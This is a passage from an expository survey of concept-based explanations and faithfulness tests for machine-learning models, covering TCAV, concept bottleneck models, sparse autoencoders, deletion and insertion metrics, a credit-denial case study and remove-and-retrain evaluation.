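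If the two sets instead contain the same number of manes, the vector becomes (0.71, 0.71, 0), and S is 0 for the first zebra and 0.57 for the second. If 70 of 100 zebras are of the first kind, the TCAV score falls from 1 to 0.3, although the model has not changed. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a variant that averages the values of S instead of counting the positive ones. That average would fall only from 0.20 to 0.17.

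### Building the concepts into the model

TCAV depends on the network having learned the concept by itself. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) learns its concepts from labels. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write its two stages, from input to concepts and from concepts to output, as

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ).

Their main example is a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. The labels were noisy, so they settled them by majority for each species. If more than half of the crows had the label "black wings", every crow got it. They trained the two stages in three ways:

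- Independent: g learns to predict the concepts from photographs, and f learns to predict the species from the true concept labels.
- Sequential: g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, errors included.
- Joint: both learn together, minimising the species error plus λ times the concept error.

The independent and sequential models misidentified 24% of the birds, the joint model 20% and an ordinary network 17.5%. All three bottleneck models got about 3% of the concepts wrong, compared with 9% for linear classifiers fitted to the ordinary network's activations, as in TCAV. On a second task, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, the bottleneck models were at least as accurate as the ordinary network.

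A user who sees a wrong concept can correct it, and f then recomputes the output. One of the bottleneck models in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) mistook a herring gull for a California gull. Herring gulls have pink legs and California gulls yellow ones. Take a simplified model with these logits:

herring gull = grey back + 3 × pink legs,

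California gull = grey back + 3 × yellow legs.

Suppose g gives "grey back" a probability of 0.9, "pink legs" 0.3 and "yellow legs" 0.6. The logits are 1.8 for "herring gull" and 2.7 for "California gull", so the softmax gives "California gull" a probability of 0.71. The list of concepts shows that leg colour determined the prediction. A birdwatcher who sees that the legs are pink sets "pink legs" to 1 and "yellow legs" to 0. The logits become 3.9 and 0.9, and the probability of "herring gull" rises to 0.95. Koh and colleagues also correct related concepts together, because they assume that a person asked about a colour will name it.

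In their sequential and joint bird models, f receives logits instead of probabilities. A probability of 1 would need an infinite logit, so they set a concept's logit to the 95th percentile of its training values to mark it as present, and to the 5th percentile to mark it as absent.

Corrections helped most in the independent model, whose second stage had learned from true labels. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts lowered the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. But in a joint model that gave the concepts very little weight (λ = 0.01), corrections slightly increased the error, because its "concepts" no longer matched their names. In all these tests, the corrections came from the dataset's labels instead of a person, so the results don't account for human mistakes. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) found that even accurate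 concept predictions can be based on the wrong part of the image or carry extra information about the class.

Labelling concepts for thousands of images is expensive. Alshami and colleagues describe newer bottleneck models that don't need these labels. Some use a model such as CLIP, which is trained on pairs of images and texts, to score how well a phrase like "black wings" matches an image. Others search the activations for recurring patterns and then name them.

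### Finding concepts without labels

A user of TCAV can only test concepts they think of. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), which extracts candidate concepts from images of a class. ACE cuts each of about 50 images into segments at three levels of detail to capture textures, parts and whole objects. It then enlarges the segments, runs them through the network and groups those with similar activations using k-means clustering. After discarding outliers, it ranks the clusters by their TCAV scores.

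For the class "police van", the tyres and the police logo ranked high, while the asphalt did not. For "basketball", the players' jerseys ranked above the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 training photographs of basketballs and found a jersey in 48 of them. The algorithm returns only groups of image segments, so a person has to name each group. When 30 people described such groups in one word, on average 56% chose the most common word or a synonym.

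ACE puts each segment into exactly one cluster, even if it shows both a wheel and a logo. CRAFT lets an image contain several concepts in different amounts. Fel and colleagues cut rectangular crops from the images that the network assigned to a class, rightly or wrongly, and record their activations in a matrix H with one row per crop. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates H as a product of two smaller matrices without negative entries:

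H ≈ U Wᵀ, with U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0.

Each column of W is a concept's direction in the hidden layer, and each row of U gives the amounts of the concepts in one crop. The row for a crop of a chain saw might have 0.7 for "saw blade" and 0.2 for "jeans". If a concept is hard to interpret, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the largest amounts of it and factorises their activations at an earlier layer, where the concept may split into simpler ones. It ranks the concepts by their Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variation in the output comes from varying each concept's amount.

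Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) show in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that these methods all rebuild the activations from a small set of directions, but under different restrictions. K-means, for example, allows only one direction per segment. On ResNet50, its relative reconstruction error was 0.66, compared with 0.57 for non-negative factorisation and 0.54 for principal component analysis, which allows negative amounts. However, the concepts from principal component analysis changed much more when the researchers used different subsets of the images.

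Kůr and colleagues point out that concept scores describe the output computed from the rebuilt activations, which can differ from the original output. They prove that the difference is at most the reconstruction error times a constant, which depends on how strongly the rest of the network can amplify a change. Perfect reconstruction would therefore guarantee the same output, but with an error of 0.57 the bound guarantees little about how close the outputs are. *FACE* (2025) addresses this by penalising the factorisation when the rebuilt activations lead to different predictions.

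### Sparse autoencoders

ACE and CRAFT explain one class at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for the features of a whole layer, often in a language model. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, start from the observation that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One possible reason is that a network represents more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature a direction of its own. Their SAE encodes the activations h as a longer list of feature activations a, and decodes that list to rebuild h:

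a = ReLU(Mh + b),

ĥ = Mᵀa.

The rows of M are the feature directions, each of length one. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σ|a_i|.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second, weighted by α, keeps most features at zero. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with activations (1.2, 1.6). An SAE could represent them as 1.2 of a feature with direction (1, 0) plus 1.6 of one with direction (0, 1), at a penalty of 2.8α. If it also has a feature with direction (0.6, 0.8), 2 units of that feature alone give the same activations at a penalty of 2α. Training favours directions that often occur in the data because they allow the SAE to reconstruct activations at a lower penalty.

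*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a more general form, with separate matrices for encoding and decoding. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), older methods of this kind usually run an optimisation for every h, which is too slow for modern language models. An SAE only has to evaluate the encoding formula.

The features are identified only by number, so Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 label them, using a procedure from earlier work. The language model receives passages on which a feature is active and writes a description. It then uses the description to predict the feature's activations on other passages. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. The label "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, whereas "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which makes it useless as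 a description.

Later work often uses simpler tests, which *Group-SAE* (2024) describes. In detection, a second language model uses the label to judge whether a passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, it also uses the label, but judges whether the highlighted words in a passage activate the feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that labelling 540 features this way cost about $50, including $45 for scoring.

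These scores measure whether a label matches the inputs that activate a feature. Measuring the feature's effect on the output takes a separate experiment. When Cunningham and colleagues removed a feature that was active on apostrophes, the logit for a following "s", as in "let's", fell the most.

For image models, *Discover-then-Name* (2024) trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on CLIP's image activations. It then names each feature by choosing, from a long list of texts, the one whose CLIP representation is closest to the feature's direction. Naming the features this way requires no labeled images, but the names are limited to the texts on the list. Adding a linear classifier on top of the named features produces a concept bottleneck model.

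### What each method needs and returns

These methods all rely on data that somebody selected, but they use it at different points. Choosing different examples for TCAV can change the explanation without changing the model, whereas if a CBM is trained on labels, those labels affect the model itself.

| Method | What it needs | What it outputs | What people choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | a trained network, concept examples and random examples | a score from 0 to 1 for one concept and one class | the concept and both sets of examples |
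| CBM with labels | training data with concept labels | predicted concepts for each input, which a user can correct | the list of concepts and the labels |
| ACE and CRAFT | a trained network and images of one class | ranked groups of image pieces, without names | the images, and the names afterwards |
| SAE | a trained network and many recorded activations | the active features for each input | the texts or images behind the activations, and the labelling model or list of names |

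## Testing faithfulness by removing parts of the input

If an explanation correctly marks the features behind a prediction, removing those features should change the model's score. Many tests of faithfulness are based on this idea. They need only the model, the input and a way to represent a missing feature, such as a grey patch or a deleted word, so evaluators can run them without knowing how the model reached its output. The tests differ in which features they remove, how many they remove at once and which change in the score counts as a good result. These differences can determine which of two explanations is rated more faithful.

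### The main tests

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares eight tests of this kind, and the formulas below follow the paper's. In each formula, s is the score of the class that the model predicted for the complete input x. It remains the score of that class when features are removed, even if the model then predicts a different one.

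Two of the tests apply to a rationale R, a set of features without individual scores. DeYoung and colleagues introduced them in 2020 for text classifiers:

comprehensiveness(R) = s(x) − s(x without R),

sufficiency(R) = s(x) − s(only R).

High comprehensiveness means the score depended on R. Sufficiency measures a loss, so a low value is better and means that R alone nearly reproduces the score. Suppose a classifier gives the review "a great film" a 0.95 probability of being positive. The probability is 0.55 without the word "great" and 0.90 with that word alone. The rationale "great" then has a comprehensiveness of 0.40 and a sufficiency loss of 0.05.

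An attribution provides a rationale of any size k, namely the set S_k of the k features with the highest scores. Plotting s(x without S_k) against k gives the deletion curve, which should fall quickly if the attribution is faithful. Plotting s(only S_k) gives the insertion curve, which should rise quickly. Petsiuk and colleagues, who proposed this pair for image classifiers in 2018, set deleted pixels to zero but started the insertion curve from a blurred copy of the image. The area under a curve reduces it to one number. With L equal steps, it is roughly the average height:

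deletion = 1/(L+1) × Σ_k s(x without S_k),

insertion = 1/(L+1) × Σ_k s(only S_k),

where k runs from 0 to L. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) averages the drops in the score instead of the scores:

AOPC = 1/(L+1) × Σ_k [s(x) − s(x without S_k)].

AOPC equals s(x) minus the deletion average, so the two measures rank explanations identically if they remove features in the same way. In practice they may remove features differently. Samek and colleagues, who introduced AOPC, replaced regions of 9 by 9 pixels with random values.

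The curves depend only on the order of the features. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, also uses the size of the attributions φ. It treats them as predictions of how much the score will fall when someone subtracts the amounts I from the features:

infidelity = E[ (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])² ],

where E is the average over a chosen distribution of perturbations I. Low values are good. Faithfulness correlation draws random subsets S with a fixed number n of features, replaces each subset with baseline values and computes

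faithfulness correlation = corr( s(x) − s(x without S), Σ_{i in S} φ_i ).

Multiplying every attribution by ten leaves this correlation unchanged, whereas it would usually ruin the infidelity.

### Opposite results on the toy model

We can calculate all of these measures exactly for the toy model s = 0.8(x1 + x2 − x1·x2) + 0.2·x3. Stripes on the flank (x1) and neck (x2) are redundant with each other, since either alone adds 0.8, and the mane (x3) adds 0.2. The complete input scores 1.

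The rationale {x1} contains only the flank stripes. The score is 0.8 with these stripes alone, so the sufficiency loss is 0.2. The score stays at 1 without them, so comprehensiveness is 0. The rationale {x3}, the mane, has a sufficiency loss of 0.8 and a comprehensiveness of 0.2. The flank stripes are therefore the better explanation by sufficiency but the worse one by comprehensiveness. Both rankings are right about the model, because one set of stripes is nearly enough for the full score, but the mane is the only feature that no other feature can replace.

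Longer rationales don't remove the conflict. Keeping only {x1, x3} reproduces the score perfectly, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2 because the neck stripes remain. The rationale {x1, x2} has a higher comprehensiveness of 0.8, but its sufficiency loss is 0.2.

The deletion and insertion curves also give conflicting results. If an attribution ranks the features in the order x1, x2, x3, the score along the deletion curve is 1, 1, 0.2, 0, with an average of 0.55. Along the insertion curve it is 0, 0.8, 0.8, 1, with an average of 0.65. For the order x1, x3, x2, both averages are 0.70. Moving x3, the mane, up the ranking therefore improves the insertion result and worsens the deletion result.

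Infidelity and faithfulness correlation can each contradict themselves when the evaluator changes a setting. The table compares the gradient with Integrated Gradients.

| Test | Gradient (0, 0, 0.2) | Integrated Gradients (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Infidelity, removing one feature | 0 | 0.107 |
| Infidelity, removing two features | 0.213 | 0.107 |
| Infidelity, removing all three | 0.64 | 0 |
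| Infidelity, Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.014 |
| Faithfulness correlation, subsets of one | 1 | −1 |
| Faithfulness correlation, subsets of two | −1 | 1 |

The gradient exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, and Integrated Gradients exactly predicts the effect of removing all three. The gradient also does better under small noise. The correlation between attributions and drops reverses completely when pairs of features are removed instead of single features. Only removing both sets of stripes produces a large drop, and Integrated Gradients gives that pair the highest total of the three pairs, while the gradient gives it the lowest.

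Such reversals can also have causes other than redundancy. Shanklin and colleagues constructed a model with four features and three attributions for the same output. One attribution is best on infidelity, another on sufficiency and the third on comprehensiveness. Adding a feature never lowers this model's score, so the reversals don't depend on features that work against the predicted class.

### Disagreement on real models

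Krishna and colleagues found that explanation methods disagree on real models, and this disagreement can affect what a user concludes. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) explained the predictions of LayoutLMv3, a model that processes a document's text, layout and image together. For one collection of scanned documents, attention weights placed up to 80% of the most important features in the image, while Integrated Gradients gave most importance to the text and some to the layout. An engineer asking whether the model classifies these documents by their words would get opposite answers from the two methods.

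Tests of faithfulness disagree, so they cannot settle the matter. In 2020, Tomsett and colleagues checked the reliability of the tests used for heat maps, using methods from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. According to Shanklin and colleagues, Tomsett's group found that the tests did not measure the same notion of faithfulness.

Newer comparisons have had more mixed results. Saifullah and colleagues evaluated 13 explanation methods with 17 measures on eight datasets and four models. AOPC, sufficiency and faithfulness correlation ranked the methods similarly, but neither infidelity nor monotonicity correlated with any other faithfulness measure. Monotonicity is a yes-or-no check of whether the score changes in only one direction as features are replaced in order. The result was nearly always "no", because a little noise anywhere in the curve makes the check fail. Infidelity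 was almost the same for every method except the two based on attention. Saifullah and colleagues consider both measures unsuitable for these models.

The reversal between subset sizes in the toy model did not appear in their results. Faithfulness correlation ranked the methods very similarly whether they replaced 20%, 40% or 60% of the features. But these rankings are based on averages over whole datasets, which can be similar even if the tests give different results for many individual predictions. Those differences matter to someone who receives an explanation of a single decision.

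Infidelity can still be informative, as it agreed moderately with a different kind of test in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026). That test builds a small predictor from the explanations and measures how well it reproduces the model's outputs on new data. Over 1,040 combinations of dataset, model and data split, the test's ranking of four explanation methods had an average rank correlation of 0.433 with infidelity and 0.452 with faithfulness correlation. The infidelity calculation used Gaussian noise with a scale of 0.2 standard deviations, and another scale could give a different result.

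An explanation method can also score well because the test repeats the method's own calculation. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and Feature Ablation, a form of occlusion, on 32 datasets. One of their tests, Faithfulness Estimate, perturbs features, as Feature Ablation does, and correlates the resulting changes with the attributions. Feature Ablation scored 0.83 on this test, Kernel SHAP 0.42 and LIME 0.12, for models with F1-scores (a measure of accuracy) of 80 to 85% and samples that all models classified correctly. When the researchers instead removed features in order of importance and tracked the output, the three methods scored 0.44, 0.45 and 0.45. The researchers attribute Feature Ablation's high scores partly to its similarity to the test.

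Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, proved that occlusion always achieves the best possible value on two faithfulness measures. One checks whether the prediction changes when the word ranked most important is removed. The other compares the explanation's ranking of the words with their ranking by how much the prediction changes when each is removed alone. Occlusion scores each word by that change, so no other explanation can do better.

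Occlusion was also the best method overall in the comparison by Saifullah and colleagues. Their tests used the same groups of features and the same baselines as the explanation methods, which may have helped occlusion. But this overlap cannot fully explain a high rank, because raw attention weights, which involve no removal, did about as well on faithfulness.

### Three choices behind each test

Shanklin and colleagues describe all eight tests with one formula, which they call the faithfulness functional:

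faithfulness(e) = A[ ℓ(ω) ], with ω drawn from ν.

Here e is the explanation, and the test designer chooses the other three components. The distribution ν determines which altered inputs the model processes for comparison. The assessment ℓ defines what counts in the explanation's favour in each comparison. The aggregation A combines the assessments into one number, usually their average. For infidelity, ν is the distribution of perturbations, ℓ is minus the squared error of the predicted change, and A is the average.

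| Test | Altered input | What counts in the explanation's favour | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | x after a random perturbation | a small error in the predicted change | average |
| Faithfulness correlation | random subsets of one size replaced | larger drops for subsets with larger attributions | correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | rationale removed | a drop in the score | one comparison |
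| AOPC | top features removed, at several sizes | a drop in the score | average |
| PGI | top features perturbed, at several sizes | a change in either direction | average |
| Sufficiency | only the rationale kept | a high score | one comparison |
| Insertion | top features restored, at several sizes | a high score | average |
| PGU | all except the top features perturbed | little change in either direction | average |

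PGI and PGU stand for the prediction gap on important and on unimportant features. The table makes small differences between metrics easy to find. For example, AOPC and PGI are both computed by altering the top features, but if altering the top feature raises the model's score by 0.3, the explanation's PGI improves while its AOPC gets worse.

So that their formula doesn't distort the original tests, Shanklin and colleagues require each reconstruction to rank any two explanations exactly as the original test does. They also require choosing the altered inputs without further use of the model's scores. The formula covers only tests that leave the model fixed, so it excludes those that retrain the model after removing features.

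They conclude that the tests check different claims. A rationale can be read as "the score depends on these features" or "these features are enough for the score". Attributions can be read as predictions of how much the score will change, or only as a ranking. Faithfulness requires the claim to be accurate, so an evaluator must first decide what the claim is. On this view, no test is correct in general, and the evaluator has to justify the three choices for the purpose at hand.

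On the rival view, the tests all measure one quantity imperfectly, so their disagreement is measurement error and the remedy is better tests. Some evidence fits this view. A monotonicity check that fails because of slight noise is a bad test of any claim. Estimates from a few random subsets vary from run to run. Removing features can also create inputs unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output on them may reveal little about the original prediction. Shanklin and colleagues cite work that found some of the tests too unreliable for real use.

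But measurement error can't explain the toy model's results, which are exact. More samples would not bring infidelity under single-feature removal any closer to infidelity under removal of all three features. This suggests comparing two tests as the number of samples grows. If their results converge, at least part of their disagreement was error, and if a gap remains, they measure different things. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that some choices, such as the baseline that stands for a missing feature, could count as either a source of error or a difference in what is measured, depending on the setting.

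### Reasons for refusing credit

The case study concerns credit denials, which lenders in the United States are legally required to explain. A lender that refuses credit must send the applicant a notice with the "principal reasons". The official interpretation of the rules says that these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. It does not prescribe a method for identifying them, and the lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant. The notices discourage discrimination by making lenders state their reasons, and they help applicants correct errors or improve their next application.

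Nair and colleagues, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, proposed a procedure for writing such notices in 2022, and the bank later applied for a patent. The procedure works as follows:

1. Group related features into factors that an applicant can understand, such as credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Use Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score among the factors. The score s is the log-odds of default, so a high score counts against the applicant.
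4. Name the k factors with the largest shares.

The procedure selects reasons and was not meant as a test, but it implies one. Shanklin and colleagues prove that it ranks all notices N with k factors exactly as this variant of faithfulness correlation does:

faithfulness(N) = corr( s(x) − s(x with D replaced), |N ∩ D| / k ).

D is a random group of factors whose values are replaced with the reference profile's, and |N ∩ D| / k is the share of the notice's factors that are in D. The random draw favours groups that contain only a few of the factors or nearly all of them. A notice scores well if the model's score falls most when D contains many of the factors the notice names. A lender using this procedure would have to defend its choice of reference profile and its treatment of factors that interact.

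The setting gives fairly clear guidance on the reference profile. The notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, so the comparison should be with the standard for approval. One of the example methods in the official interpretation compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. An applicant who wants to qualify next time also learns more from a comparison with someone who barely qualified than with someone far above the passing score. The procedure permits such a reference, but the illustration by Nair and colleagues uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every predictor. Shanklin and colleagues therefore consider some versions of the procedure justified and think others need further argument.

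Interactions between features are harder to explain. In one example, a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values divide the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each interacting factor, so a notice limited to two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting delinquency or inquiries. If the lender's records overstated the applicant's use of credit, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check that entry.

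Sufficiency and comprehensiveness disagree here too. If the application kept only delinquency and inquiries, 5.5 of the total difference of 9.5 would remain, more than for any other pair, so sufficiency supports the notice that Shapley values produce. Replacing those two factors lowers the log-odds by 5.5, but replacing delinquency and one of the interacting factors lowers them by 7. The notice should therefore name one of the interacting factors instead of inquiries if it is judged by comprehensiveness.

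Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would not solve the problem in general. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor gets any credit. The stripes in the toy model behave this way.

Shanklin and colleagues do not choose between the two treatments. Dividing joint effects avoids counting the same effect twice, but the rules don't require a notice to report shares, and the purpose of helping applicants can favour a different order. A lender that uses Shapley values would have to explain why shares of responsibility should decide which reasons it discloses. The case study leaves the assessment and the aggregation to future work. Even with detailed rules and stated purposes, the analysis narrows the choice of test but still leaves more than one. The lender then chooses among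 them, which is the situation Bordt and colleagues warned about.

### Explanations optimised for the test

If a test measured faithfulness, researchers could search directly for the explanation with the best score. Zhou and Shah did this for a sentiment classifier, scoring each ranking of the words by its average comprehensiveness over all sizes minus its average sufficiency loss. Their search tries each word as the most important one, keeps the 100 best partial rankings and extends them word by word until every word has a rank. It reached a score of 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME, the best of the usual methods, and 0.006 for random rankings. It took 4.4 seconds per explanation, slightly less than LIME.

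A search that optimises the deletion score might find sequences of deletions that move the score without describing how the model works. This objection is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) raises a similar suspicion about SHAP's good deletion scores on photographs. SHAP's noisy maps may have marked pixels to which the network is oddly sensitive but which have no meaning for the image.

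Zhou and Shah tested the objection in three ways.

- They scored the rankings on measures that the search had not optimised. Removing 25% of the words in the search's order was enough to change the prediction, compared with 28% for LIME. LIME did better on the correlation between the ranking and the effects of removing single words, 0.53 to 0.44. On one measure a random ranking was best, which Zhou and Shah trace to a flaw in the measure.
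- They added noise to the rankings. If a word mattered only in one particular half-deleted sentence, a small change of order should ruin the score. The search's scores fell slightly faster than LIME's on some measures, but its comprehensiveness remained the highest even after many words had changed places.
- They altered texts so that the label depended on known words. When these were single inserted words, the search found all of them, as LIME and occlusion did. When the label depended on replaced words throughout the text, it found 60% and SHAP 65%.

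Zhou and Shah conclude that these results largely dispel the concern. The check on altered texts is the most informative of the three, because the measures in the other two also remove words and could share any weakness of the target measure. On the altered texts, the search did about as well as established methods and mostly lost the clear lead it had on the target measure. Its largest advantage came when only one class contained inserted sentences. In that case, finding the inserted text is almost the same task as maximising comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

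*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), by contrast, found that simple methods could achieve much better and sometimes near-optimal scores on the usual measures for rationales, without producing rationales that anyone would reasonably call more faithful. The two findings are compatible, because optimising for a test can produce a decent explanation, but a high score doesn't prove that it did. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) adds that a measure can lose its validity over time, because evidence that it tracked quality among older methods doesn't carry over to methods designed to score well on it.

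Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train a second neural network to produce heat maps with good insertion and deletion curves. Their method, Ra-NEM, leaves the classifier unchanged and repeats these steps during training:

1. The second network reads the classifier's hidden activations for an image and gives every pixel a score.
2. The program adds random noise to the scores and selects the k highest, with k itself chosen at random. The noise turns the selection into a lottery in which pixels with high scores have better chances.
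3. The program replaces all other pixels with black, a blurred copy of the image or random values.
4. The classifier processes the result, and training adjusts the second network to raise the probability of the class originally predicted.

Because k is random, raising this probability on average raises the whole insertion curve. After training, the network needs no search and produces a heat map in about 0.004 seconds. RISE, which runs the classifier on many randomly masked copies of an image, took almost 13 seconds.

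On 1,000 photographs and four classifiers, Ra-NEM had the highest average for the insertion area minus the deletion area, at 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for Integrated Gradients. Ra-NEM came first on three classifiers but only fifth on VGG16, where it was 0.139 behind RISE. Møller and colleagues suspect this happens because Ra-NEM predicts the heat map instead of optimising it for each image, so it sometimes marks the wrong area.

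They argue that Ra-NEM doesn't merely exploit the details of one test. It trains with three ways of filling the gaps and with every number of pixels, and its heat maps change little when the input changes slightly. It also did well on a separate measure, the share of pixels one must remove before the classifier changes its prediction. On ResNet50 that share was 17%, compared with 24% for RISE.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the separate measure also removes pixels and fills the gaps with zeros, one of the three fillings used to train Ra-NEM. Møller and colleagues checked whether the ranking of methods depends on the filling, and Ra-NEM ranked first with all three they tried. But those were noise, zeros and blur, the same three used in training. A filling not used in training would have been a better test.

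In the toy model, a misleading explanation can get the best score. The order x1, x3, x2 has the best insertion average, 0.70, but it puts flank stripes first and neck stripes last, although the formula treats them identically. It is a correct order for restoring the features, because the second set of stripes adds nothing once the first is there. But a reader who takes it as a description of the model would wrongly conclude that neck stripes matter less than the mane.

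A single ranking may not identify the best features to remove for every number of removals. In the toy model, removing the mane lowers the score most if only one feature is removed, but removing both sets of stripes lowers it most if two are. No ranking can give both answers. Møller and colleagues prove that optimising the curve finds the best subset of every size if each best subset contains the smaller ones. They acknowledge that this condition is unrealistic for many models, but point out that any method that reports a single heat map relies on the same assumption.

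A more drastic option is to change the model. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) describes how to train a classifier so that its explanations get better insertion and deletion scores. This may produce a classifier that is easier to explain, but the better scores aren't evidence that the explanation method has improved, and they give no information about the original classifier.

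An optimised explanation is therefore informative about how the score responds to the particular way of removing features it was optimised for. The objection is strongest when the altered inputs look nothing like real ones. Blacking out thousands of scattered pixels in a photograph may lower the score because the classifier was not trained on such images, and an optimiser will use that weakness if it improves the curve.

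## Correcting for the unnatural inputs that removal creates

When removing part of an input lowers the score, the cause may be lost evidence or a distribution shift, meaning that the altered inputs differ from those used in training.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much unnatural inputs can lower a network's accuracy. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed to recognise the objects was therefore still in the pictures, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen such pictures.

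### Retraining after removal

Their remedy, called ROAR for "remove and retrain", works as follows:

1. Train a classifier and use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of pixels, say 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
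4. Do the same with randomly ranked pixels. A good attribution method should lower the accuracy more than the random ranking does.

Hooker and colleagues first tested retraining on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They ranked the twelve useless features first, the worst possible order. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. When they retrained it, accuracy stayed level until all twelve had been removed.

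They then applied ROAR to three large image datasets. Removing the pixels ranked highest by Gradients, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation lowered accuracy less than removing random pixels. SmoothGrad, which averages the attributions for several noisy copies of an image, was no better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the attributions before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better.

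The main objection to ROAR is that the retrained network is not the one that the attribution method explained. When two features are always equal in the data, a faithful attribution favours the one that the explained network uses. ROAR removes that feature, but the retrained network can use the other and do just as well, so the attribution scores badly even though it was right. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed features very likely mattered to the original network too. If accuracy stays level, the result is harder to interpret, because the removed features may have been either useless or redundant.

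### Negative scores and the case for keeping features

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) identified another reason why good attributions can fail ROAR in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*. Removing the highest-scoring features first leaves those with negative scores in place, and these can reveal the class. Suppose whiskers are visible in 90 of 100 cat photographs and 60 of 100 dog photographs, so they count towards "cat" and against "dog". ROAR deletes them from the cat photographs, where their score is positive, and leaves them in the dog photographs. A retrained network can then recognise 60 of the dogs by their whiskers, because no cat photograph still shows any.

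A feature can have a negative score even when it supports the class. If it raises the dog logit from 0 to 1 and the cat logit from 0 to 2, the softmax probability of "dog" falls from 0.50 to 0.27.

One remedy is to rank features by the absolute value of their scores, so that strongly negative features are also removed. Another is KEAR ("keep and retrain"), which keeps the top-ranked features, removes the rest and retrains the model. Higher accuracy then indicates a better explanation. Hooker and colleagues had tried this in an appendix and found that it barely distinguished the methods. Cai and colleagues reply that this comparison exaggerated ROAR's ability to tell methods apart, because it included methods such as VarGrad, whose scores are never negative and which therefore avoided the leak.

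Cai and colleagues also reduced the computation needed. KAFT ("keep and fine-tune") continues training the explained network on a fifth of the training images instead of starting from scratch. KAFT-C trains only the classification head, the network's last layer. With a tenth of the images and a tenth of the training rounds, it is about 100 times faster than KEAR. It also partly addresses the objection that retraining produces a different network, since the hidden layers stay the same.

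They compared three attribution methods on handwritten digits (MNIST) and two collections of small photographs (CIFAR-10 and STL10). The table gives the accuracy in per cent after they removed 90% of the features.

| Test | Data and network | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR (lower is better) | MNIST, small convolutional network | 78.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 97.0 |
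| | CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 63.3 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 79.5 |
| | STL10, EfficientNet | 60.2 | 62.2 | 65.9 | 60.7 |
| KEAR (higher is better) | MNIST | 78.6 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| | STL10 | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 72.0 |
| KAFT-C (higher is better) | MNIST | 32.9 | 59.2 | 74.2 | 96.5 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 19.1 | 19.8 | 23.9 | 31.6 |
| | STL10 | 15.3 | 19.2 | 19.6 | 36.3 |

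ROAR reproduces the earlier result that every method does worse than random. In the KEAR test, which keeps the top features instead of removing them, every method does better than random and Integrated Gradients does best. But on CIFAR-10, its lead over SmoothGrad is smaller than the variation between runs.

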